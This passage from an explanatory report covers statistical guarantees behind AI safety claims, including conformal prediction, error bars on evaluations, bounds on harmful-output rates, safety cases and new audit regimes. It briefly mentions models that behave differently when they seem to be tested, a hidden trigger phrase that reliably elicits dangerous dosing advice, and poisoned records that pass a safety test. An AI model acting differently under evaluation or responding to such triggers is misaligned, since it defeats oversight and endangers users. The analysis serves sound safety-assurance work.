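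The measured error rates don't apply to fairness bounds, which rely on different assumptions, so a 50% error rate in cluster tests doesn't mean that a fairness bound fails half the time. The reassuring result from Miller and Hosanagar may not apply either. One of their explanations is that firms have a reason to be careful because they lose money when they act on a false winner. When a developer wrongly certifies a model as fair, most of the harm falls on the people the model misjudges, and the developer may never hear about it.

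## Coverage guarantees and error bars for language models

Brain-imaging software reported incorrect error rates because it assumed the wrong pattern in random noise. Conformal prediction avoids that kind of mistake by assuming very little about the model or the data. It turns the output of any model, even a bad one, into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Developers can get it from libraries such as MAPIE, for scikit-learn models, and TorchCP, for PyTorch neural networks.

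Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call the method "easy-to-understand, easy-to-use, and general". The most common version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code. Suppose a company has a model that sorts customers' messages into billing, refunds and technical problems, and gives each category a probability. The developer collects 99 messages that the model has never seen, has people label them with the right category, and then does the following:

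1. For each message, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right category.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.80.
3. For each new message, return every category that scores 0.80 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives a new message 0.60 for billing, 0.30 for refunds and 0.10 for technical problems, the answer is the set "billing or refunds".

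In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If no two scores are equal,

1 − α ≤ Pr(the set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration messages and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. The new message's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the set contains the right category. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger and less useful.

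### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over all cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Suppose the sets contain the right category for 95% of messages from nine-tenths of the customers, but for only 45% of messages from the rest, who write in a language the model handles badly. Average coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, so the guarantee holds. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets always contain the truth for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. The same problem arises with rare outcomes. If 5% of patients have cancer, a diagnostic tool could leave cancer out of the set for all of them and still reach 95% coverage.

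A developer can also create a badly served group by accident. Suppose the company replies automatically whenever the set has a single category and passes everything else to an employee. Suppose also that 60% of messages get a single category, which is right 85% of the time, and that the larger sets contain the right category 97.5% of the time. Average coverage is again 90%, but 15% of the automatic replies are based on the wrong category. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each size of set, which would reveal this problem.

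The usual remedy is to calibrate separately for each group. The developer has to choose the groups beforehand and find enough labelled cases for each. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases has no valid cut-off, so its sets must include every possible answer. Calibrating once by language and once by age doesn't guarantee coverage for older people who write in a particular language, just as the separate checks by sex and race in the fairness example missed Black women.

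No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every kind of case with finite data and no assumptions about the distribution, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. They instead try to improve coverage where a classifier is confident and wrong, and their method generally did so on several image datasets.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. The company calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for every message, so its real coverage depends on which messages happened to be in the calibration set. The coverage it gets follows a Beta distribution,

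coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With a 90% target and 100 calibration cases, true coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the distribution is Beta(901, 100) and the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. If 1,000 companies each calibrated on 100 messages, about 450 would have true coverage below 90%, including about 55 below 85%.

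Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) reaches a similar view from simulations and concludes that, with 100 cases, the standard guarantee is a poor predictor of a particular model's coverage.

A stricter guarantee applies to the particular calibration set the developer has. With 100 cases, a developer who sets the cut-off at the 96th smallest score, instead of the 91st as in the standard method, can have at least 95% confidence that true coverage is 90% or more. This raises average coverage to 95%, which makes the prediction sets larger. With 1,000 cases, average coverage only has to rise to about 91.5%. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024) recommends the stricter version when it is critical that the deployed model meets the guarantee. Most assurance claims fit that description,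 because a company making one has a single product with a single calibration set.

Nobody seems to have tested whether developers understand coverage guarantees. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) warns that marginal coverage is easy to mistake for coverage of each individual case, and that inexperienced users may misinterpret it, just as they do p-values. The warning is plausible and comes from specialists, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

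In a preregistered experiment, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) gave people no help, a fixed number of the model's top answers, or conformal sets, and found that the conformal sets improved decisions. But the researchers had calibrated the sets themselves. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) still found no clear account of how these sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

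### Guarantees on what a language model writes

A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, so returning every plausible one is impractical. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete the doubtful parts of a single answer.

In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score depends on how many of these also contain it. The program deletes the claims that score below a cut-off and merges the rest. To choose the cut-off, the researchers check every claim for each calibration question and find the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. They then take a quantile of these values, as in the example with the customers' messages. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything left in the answer is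 true.

On requests for short biographies, the method raised the share of entirely correct answers from less than a third to about 80%, but removed around half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto write in their abstract that the method needs "very few human-annotated samples". A small sample is enough for the guarantee to hold on average, but a single deployment can still fall well short of its target. They labelled 50 questions per dataset and repeatedly split them into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. The measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a system with an 80% target could easily score 71%. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 questions, but calibrating on 25 would leave a large uncertainty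 however large the test set was.

The guarantee also depends on who judges whether claims are true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the data themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, and they counted subjective claims as acceptable. A company that uses crowd workers or another model for labelling gets a guarantee that those labellers would approve the answer. If they tend to accept a certain kind of false claim, the calibrated system will tend to let it through.

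An empty answer counts as correct, because it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that filtering often leaves little or nothing when the target is high. Suppose a system deletes everything in 60% of its answers, leaves only true claims in 30%, and leaves an error in 10%. It meets a 90% target, but a quarter of its non-empty answers contain an error. In the Seldonian examples, refusals hid unsafe models in the same way. Chen and colleagues propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many of those are correct, which would prevent this confusion.

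Filtering can also remove the part of an answer that the user asked for. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 adds three powers of the imaginary number i, gets one wrong, and reaches the wrong total. The filter removes the mistake and keeps correct steps, but it can't supply the right total. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes the original method as judging each claim independently. This is a weakness in a chain of reasoning, because a later step may make no sense without an earlier one.

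For harms that vary in degree, developers can use conformal risk control, which chooses a cut-off that keeps an average loss below α. With 1,000 calibration cases, a worst possible loss of 1 and an α of 0.1, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the cut-off should bring the average loss on those cases down to 0.0991, slightly below the target, to allow for sampling error. A tool that removes names from documents could use this method to limit the average share of names it misses to 10%, but it could meet that limit and still miss every name in one document out of ten.

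### Changing the prompts, the model or the settings

Exchangeability fails when the cases in use differ from the calibration cases. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) demonstrated in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* that even a change in how the company runs the model can cause this. They kept the questions and the trained models the same and varied only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answer, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

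In the message-sorting example, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.196 and 0.02. The cut-off from the original calibration is still 0.20, so refunds, at 0.196, falls just below it and the set shrinks from "billing or refunds" to "billing". If the customer wanted a refund, the set no longer contains the right answer, even though the model ranks the categories in the same order.

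Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with 12 combinations of settings and a coverage target of 90%. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, coverage averaged 90.2% when the models were calibrated and used with the same settings. When the models ran at low temperature with a cut-off calibrated on one of the other 11 combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%. With the worst of those cut-offs for each model, it averaged 50.8%.

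These figures come from the hardest conditions in the study. Averaged over all four temperatures, coverage with mismatched settings was 84.2% on the same test, and on a set of phone commands it stayed within a few points of the target even at low temperature. But the effect could be much larger for some models, and one model's coverage fell to 22% on a text classification task. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting which combinations would fail.

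The best remedy is to recalibrate after every change of settings. This requires the people who run the model to report each change to the people who calibrated it, and a developer who rents a model over the internet may never learn that the provider has changed something. A developer who can list the possible settings can instead calibrate for each one and use the most permissive cut-off. This restored coverage in nearly every test but made the sets larger.

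Coverage also falls when the test questions come from a different subject than the calibration questions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one subject and tested them on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model's coverage was well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models' coverage was at least slightly below it on more than half.

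Their fix gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Suppose 80% of the calibration questions are about law and 20% are about medicine, but the new users ask about each equally often. Each legal question should then count 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each medical question 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. Real prompts don't fall into neat groups, so Lin and colleagues train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and derive the weights from its output. This requires a batch of prompts from the new users, but unlabeled prompts are enough.

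The repair raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the sets only modestly larger. But its theorem allows coverage to fall below 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave in the new subject, and a developer can't measure that difference without labelled answers. The abstract's phrase "preserving validity" is therefore too strong. A company that can label a few hundred new questions would do better to recalibrate on them.

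Factuality filters can also miss their targets. Chen and colleagues set a filter's cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from a small open model. The share of correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible falsehoods, and the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Calibrating on answers with the same proportion of falsehoods fixed the drop, but many more answers came back empty. Calibrating with too low a proportion did not fix it. The test was harsh because the researchers kept only falsehoods that the model classified as its own output.

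### Error bars on test scores

Companies also make claims about language models from their scores on tests, or evaluations. A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its score needs an error bar. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right,

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

and the usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 80% on 1,000 questions, that gives a range from 77.5% to 82.5%.

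Test questions often come in groups, though. If the 1,000 questions are about 100 passages of text, and a model gets the ten questions on each passage either all right or all wrong, the test has only 100 independent results. The interval should then run from 72% to 88%, which is wider than it would be if the questions were independent.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how much the results within each group of related questions vary together. With models from Anthropic, where Miller works, the clustered error on the DROP reading test was 3.05 times the simple one, so a nominal 95% interval based on the simple error would contain the true score only about 48% of the time. The ratio was 1.88 on a test with the same mathematics questions in several languages, which reduces coverage to about 70%. It was only 1.10 on another reading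 test, so the correction doesn't always matter.

Asking each question ten times has the same pitfall, because ten answers to one question don't count as ten separate questions. Miller suggests averaging the scores for each question, then calculating the error from those averages. When two models are tested on the same questions, it is also better to calculate the difference in their scores on each question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. In one of Miller's invented examples, a model leads by 3.1 points on 164 programming questions, but the 95% interval for its lead runs from −1.0 to 7.2, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

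All these intervals assume a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many important tests are too small, partly because experts are expensive. In one legal test, labelling 510 contracts cost an estimated $2 million. The researchers simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. The standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

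The 92.5% figure is an average over models of every accuracy from 0% to 100%. Safety tests often look for rare failures, and there the standard interval can be far worse. As with the t-test and the tumour classifier, a tester who sees no failures gets a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, this happens in 37% of tests with 100 requests.

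Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If a model refuses all 50 harmful requests in a test, the 95% Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to about 7%, so reporting only the observed 0% would be misleading. Their simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the standard method.

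Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. For a safety claim, the extra width is a minor drawback, because the interval's coverage never falls below the stated level. For tests with thousands of questions, they accept the standard formula, as Miller advises. For small tests with grouped questions, however, they found that clustered standard errors also failed and only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage.

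### What the software calculates

Evaluation software has made simple error bars easy to get. According to Miller, in 2024 the Inspect framework had a built-in function for the standard error, and OpenAI's evaluation framework estimated it by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times. Both calculations are wrong for grouped questions if they treat the questions as independent, and bootstrapping also did poorly in Bowyer and colleagues' small tests. SciPy, a standard Python library, can compute the Wilson interval, but developers have to know to request it.

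*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, is an attempt to fill this gap. Its documentation notes that all its methods are decades old, and that developers lacked a standard, tested package that takes a table of individual questions. The library can handle repeated answers and several models on one test. But the documentation attributes Miller's threefold error to asking the same question repeatedly, when the error came from having many questions about each passage. A user who followed that description might group repeated answers but fail to group questions about the same passage.

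Even a leading laboratory can get the error bars wrong. Miller praises Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models for giving confidence intervals for many tests, which was unusual. But the report used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests that award partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. It also did not account for the grouping of questions in reading tests, so those intervals were probably too narrow.

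For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since, and the figure doesn't cover the reports that companies publish with new models.

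The review also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their questions, while 39.3% relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. An error bar is calculated as if the questions were a random sample from a larger population, and no formula can correct for questions that weren't sampled that way. A narrow interval around a score based on easily collected questions may describe only how the model would do on more questions like them. It doesn't account for what users will ask or for a model that behaves differently when tested.

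## What such guarantees can support in a safety claim about an AI system

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions and wants to tell a regulator that its "harmful outputs are below 0.1% with 95% confidence". A developer collects 3,000 prompts, runs the chatbot once on each, and has a second language model, the grader, mark each answer as harmful or harmless. The grader marks none as harmful. The developer enters 3,000 tests and 0 failures into a library function that computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, with the failure probability δ set to 0.05. The function returns 0.0998%. The company prints "below 0.1%" in its model report and later copies the line into a letter to the regulator.

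The arithmetic is correct. If each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then

Pr(no harmful answers in n tests) = (1 − p)^n.

This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, because e^−3 ≈ 0.05. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would come up less than 5% of the time, so n clean tests bound the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests, and one in a million takes 3 million. Any failures raise the number:

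| Failures found | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Tests needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,750 | 4.75 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10,550 | 10.55 million |

The developer has to pick a row before testing. If a developer plans 3,000 tests but extends to 4,750 after finding one failure, a chatbot with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Extending the test is tempting because even a chatbot with half the permitted harm rate gets through 3,000 tests without a failure only 22% of the time.

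### From the test to the model report

The function received only two numbers, so everything else in the claim depends on how the company produced them.

The company first has to decide what counts as harm. One reviewer might count only answers that could injure someone who followed them, while another might also count answers that fail to tell a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. If 12 of the 3,000 answers have that fault and no others are harmful, the first reviewer would measure a rate of zero and the second a rate of 0.4%. The unit also matters, because at 0.1% per answer, up to 2% of conversations with 20 answers could contain something harmful, and a chatbot that gives a million answers a day could give 1,000 harmful ones.

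The bound also covers only the harm that the grader would catch. Suppose the developer tests the grader on 50 answers that doctors consider harmful, and it catches 45. Its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. If the developer splits the δ of 0.05 equally between the two estimates, the upper bound is 0.123% for answers the grader would flag and 0.123%/0.78, or about 0.16%, for all harmful answers, so the company can no longer claim 0.1%. This assumes that the 50 answers resemble the chatbot's real mistakes, which may be harder to spot.

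Doctors could grade all the answers instead. At two minutes each, 3,000 answers would take 100 hours, which a company can pay for, but 3 million would take one person about 50 working years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) likewise notes that checking whether each output of flight software is correct often takes much longer than running the program.

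The test prompts have to be a random sample of what people will ask. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must statistically represent real use, and that this isn't always easy. A developer who writes 100 questions and has a language model rephrase each one 30 times may have little more than 100 independent tests, enough to support a limit of 3% on the failure rate.

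The function also doesn't account for earlier tests. If the company tested four earlier versions and reported only the fifth, the chance that at least one unsafe version would have passed could be as high as 25%, for the same reason as with repeated runs of the Seldonian Toolkit. Repairs between tests add another problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program. The only way to rule this out, they argue, seems to be a long run without failures after the fix. A developer who patches the chatbot after one bad answer therefore needs 3,000 new prompts, because rerunning the old ones would mostly show that the patch corrected that answer.

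The tested version also has to be the one customers use. Companies often change a chatbot's hidden instructions, filters or temperature without retraining the model, and such changes were enough to break the coverage guarantees in the previous section.

Bugs in the code around the model can make the bound wrong. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 calls timed out, the program saved each as an empty answer, and the grader marked them all harmless. The company then has only 2,400 valid tests, and the correct bound is 0.125%. A developer can also get the wrong bound from correct code. A function that returns a two-sided 95% interval gives an upper end of 0.123% for 3,000 tests with no harmful answers, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

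### From the model report to the regulator

A regulator who reads "95% confidence" may take it as a 95% chance that this chatbot is safe, or may simply want to know what will happen after release. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a calculation that answers the second question directly. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting through another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

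t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we count prompts instead of hours, 3,000 clean tests give an even chance that the next 3,000 answers will all be harmless, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. The same tests support the claim that the rate of harmful answers is "below 0.1% with 95% confidence", which would probably give the regulator a different impression.

The claim also applies only to the mix of questions users were asking at the time of the test. Suppose 1% of those questions concerned drug doses, where the chatbot gives a harmful answer 2% of the time, and its rate on everything else was 0.05%. The overall rate was then 0.07%, within the limit. If a pharmacy chain starts sending its customers to the chatbot and dose questions rise to 5%, the overall rate becomes 0.15%, even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of an operating system differs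 greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one. A company can sample recent prompts and test again, but the new claim will also apply only to the questions users were asking at the time of that test.

An attacker breaks the calculation more thoroughly. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, and the average rate really is far below 0.1%. But someone looking for the phrase won't pick prompts at random, and once they find it, they can get a harmful answer every time or post the phrase online for others.

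A person can also get a harmful answer by repeating a prompt. If the chatbot varies its answers and a particular prompt produces a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts, a person who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Companies hire people to attack their models before release, which is worth doing, but a list of failed attacks doesn't give the model's failure rate, because nobody knows what population of attacks the list represents.

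Even with a representative sample of prompts, test results may not predict a model's behavior in deployment if the model responds differently when a prompt looks like a test. During evaluations, some recent models have produced text saying that they might be being tested.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for mildly harmful chatbot answers, but it would be far too high for deaths, and other industries use much stricter limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that they wrote their original paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. Even at that limit, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

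Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar figure by testing. If a flight computer has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or over a million years. Testing 10,000 computers at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

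Language models are easier to test than flight computers, since a company can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can show extreme reliability in a system that receives few inputs in real use, if testers can run those inputs quickly. In their example, a system that handles one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs about 1.3 years of testing. But a popular chatbot handles far more inputs. If it gives a million answers a day, the company would need about 11 billion tests without a failure to show that it causes a death less than once in ten years, and someone would have to grade them.

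Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first and the rest take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that it would be reliable enough only after its 23rd bug was fixed, and that finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

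The rest of the confidence has to come from other sources, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual ones weak, including a good track record. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer starts with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a laboratory that has produced five safe models, that is 6/7, which leaves about a 14% chance that the sixth isn't safe. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth model is the same kind of product as the first five, which is doubtful when each model has new abilities.

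Another candidate is a second layer of protection. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, and a separate filter misses 1% of harmful answers in its own tests. Multiplying the two gives a combined rate of 0.001%. But if the chatbot fails mainly on unusual prompts, and the filter misses half of the harmful answers to those, the real rate is about 0.05%, or 50 times higher. In experiments with separately written versions of the same program, adding versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Both papers describe the assumption of independence as unjustified.

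According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Proofs and safety cases

Some researchers conclude that safety claims should rest on proof rather than testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI aim for quantified guarantees with three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. Unlike tests on a sample of prompts, a proof can cover every input, including those an attacker would choose.

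Littlewood and Strigini had raised the main objection to this three decades earlier. A proof may contain a mistake, and someone who learns of it still knows nothing about the true failure rate. They expected better techniques to reduce that problem, and machine checking has. They thought it a more fundamental problem that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. An engineer can allow for such errors by making a bridge stronger than the model requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

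The first obstacle to proving the health chatbot safe is the specification, because nobody can write a formula that separates harmful medical advice from good advice. Proofs look much more promising for the ordinary software around a model. If an AI agent can issue refunds only through a program that rejects any payment over $100, a proof about that program holds whatever the agent writes, even if someone is trying to trick the agent. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew of no case where one had.

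The more common approach is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. In the chatbot's safety case, the 0.0998% figure would support one narrow claim about ordinary questions. The company would need separate evidence about the grader, the source of the prompts, the attacks it tried, and how quickly it could withdraw the chatbot if something went wrong. A reviewer could then accept the arithmetic but reject the sampling, which is hard to do when the whole claim is a single sentence in a letter.

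The length of a safety case can also hide a weak argument. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. One response is to calculate a confidence figure for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) and showed that these methods could give implausible results. They found little evidence that any method would be trustworthy in practice, because proponents usually offered an example with a sensible answer and no experiment.

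Such a figure could easily mislead. If a reviewer scores nine parts of the chatbot's case at 99% and one at zero, because the developer invented all the prompts, the average is 89%. Multiplying the scores gives zero, which is better here, but it also gives only 60% for ten sound parts that each score 95%. Splitting one of those parts into two would lower the product further without changing any evidence.

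The number from a statistical guarantee belongs in the safety case, next to its conditions, but the case as a whole shouldn't be given a percentage. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where people measure other risks numerically. Test results are better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. If 12 of 3,000 properly sampled answers are harmful, a claim that at most 0.1% of answers are harmful is almost certainly false, however good the rest of the argument is.

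### What the new auditors will check

In the United States, outsiders will soon examine some of these claims. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

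On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The story doesn't mention a sample size, a maximum failure rate or a confidence level.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is a good one. An auditor with a narrow brief could truthfully confirm that the chatbot company ran 3,000 tests and that the grader flagged nothing, even if nobody had examined the grader. Customers might take this confirmation as an endorsement of the chatbot, as Desai warns.

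Illinois has gone further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 1, 2028, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the framework requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The audit report must describe the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

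Neither Morrison Foerster nor the bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists a statistical standard among these requirements. The developer sets its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a statistical standard could enter through those descriptions if someone wrote one. In the meantime, developers may be reluctant to volunteer numbers, because the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises "below 0.1% with 95% confidence" in its framework takes more risk than one that promises "rigorous testing", because the auditor has something definite to check.

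The law also concerns much rarer events than the chatbot claim. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No feasible number of random prompts could show that such an event is rare enough. Evidence about use inside the company also matters. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state, normally every three months.

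Most non-specialist developers will never deal with one of these auditors. The Illinois audits apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. A hospital or small company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and gets its error bars from a library falls outside both arrangements.

Two laboratories have also let assessors work inside the company. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. For a statistical claim, this may be more valuable than an annual audit, because someone inside can find out how many times the company ran a test, which results it discarded, and whether it released the version it tested. Outsiders still won't see everything, because both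 companies can require some redactions and OpenAI can ask for delays in publication.

### What a claim should disclose

NIST's guide asks for ε and the unit of privacy in any claim about differential privacy. A claim about harmful outputs needs a slightly longer list:

- **The definition of harm and the unit.** Apple's ε of 1 or 2 applied to each item a phone sent, but one person's total could reach 14 a day.
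- **The number of tests and failures, and the formula for the bound.** In the tumour example, the t-test had a stated failure probability of 5% and a real one of 61%.
- **Who or what graded the answers, and how often it was wrong.** Mohri and Hashimoto had to label their own data after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels.
- **Where and when the company got the prompts, and how many are independent.** On one reading test, ignoring groups of related questions made the error bars about a third as wide as they should have been.
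- **Every test run, and the rule for stopping.** Ten looks at an A/B test raise the false positive rate from 5% to 19%.
- **How many answers were empty, refused or missing.** A factuality filter can meet a 90% target even when a quarter of its non-empty answers contain an error.
- **The exact model version, settings and filters.** On one hard test, coverage fell from 90% to 64% when models ran at a low temperature with a cut-off from other settings.
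- **The library version, and who has tested the code.** Cebere and colleagues found errors that broke a stated guarantee in 7 of 12 libraries.
- **Which attacks the number leaves out.** Four false records among 1,000 were enough to get a worthless policy through a Seldonian safety test.
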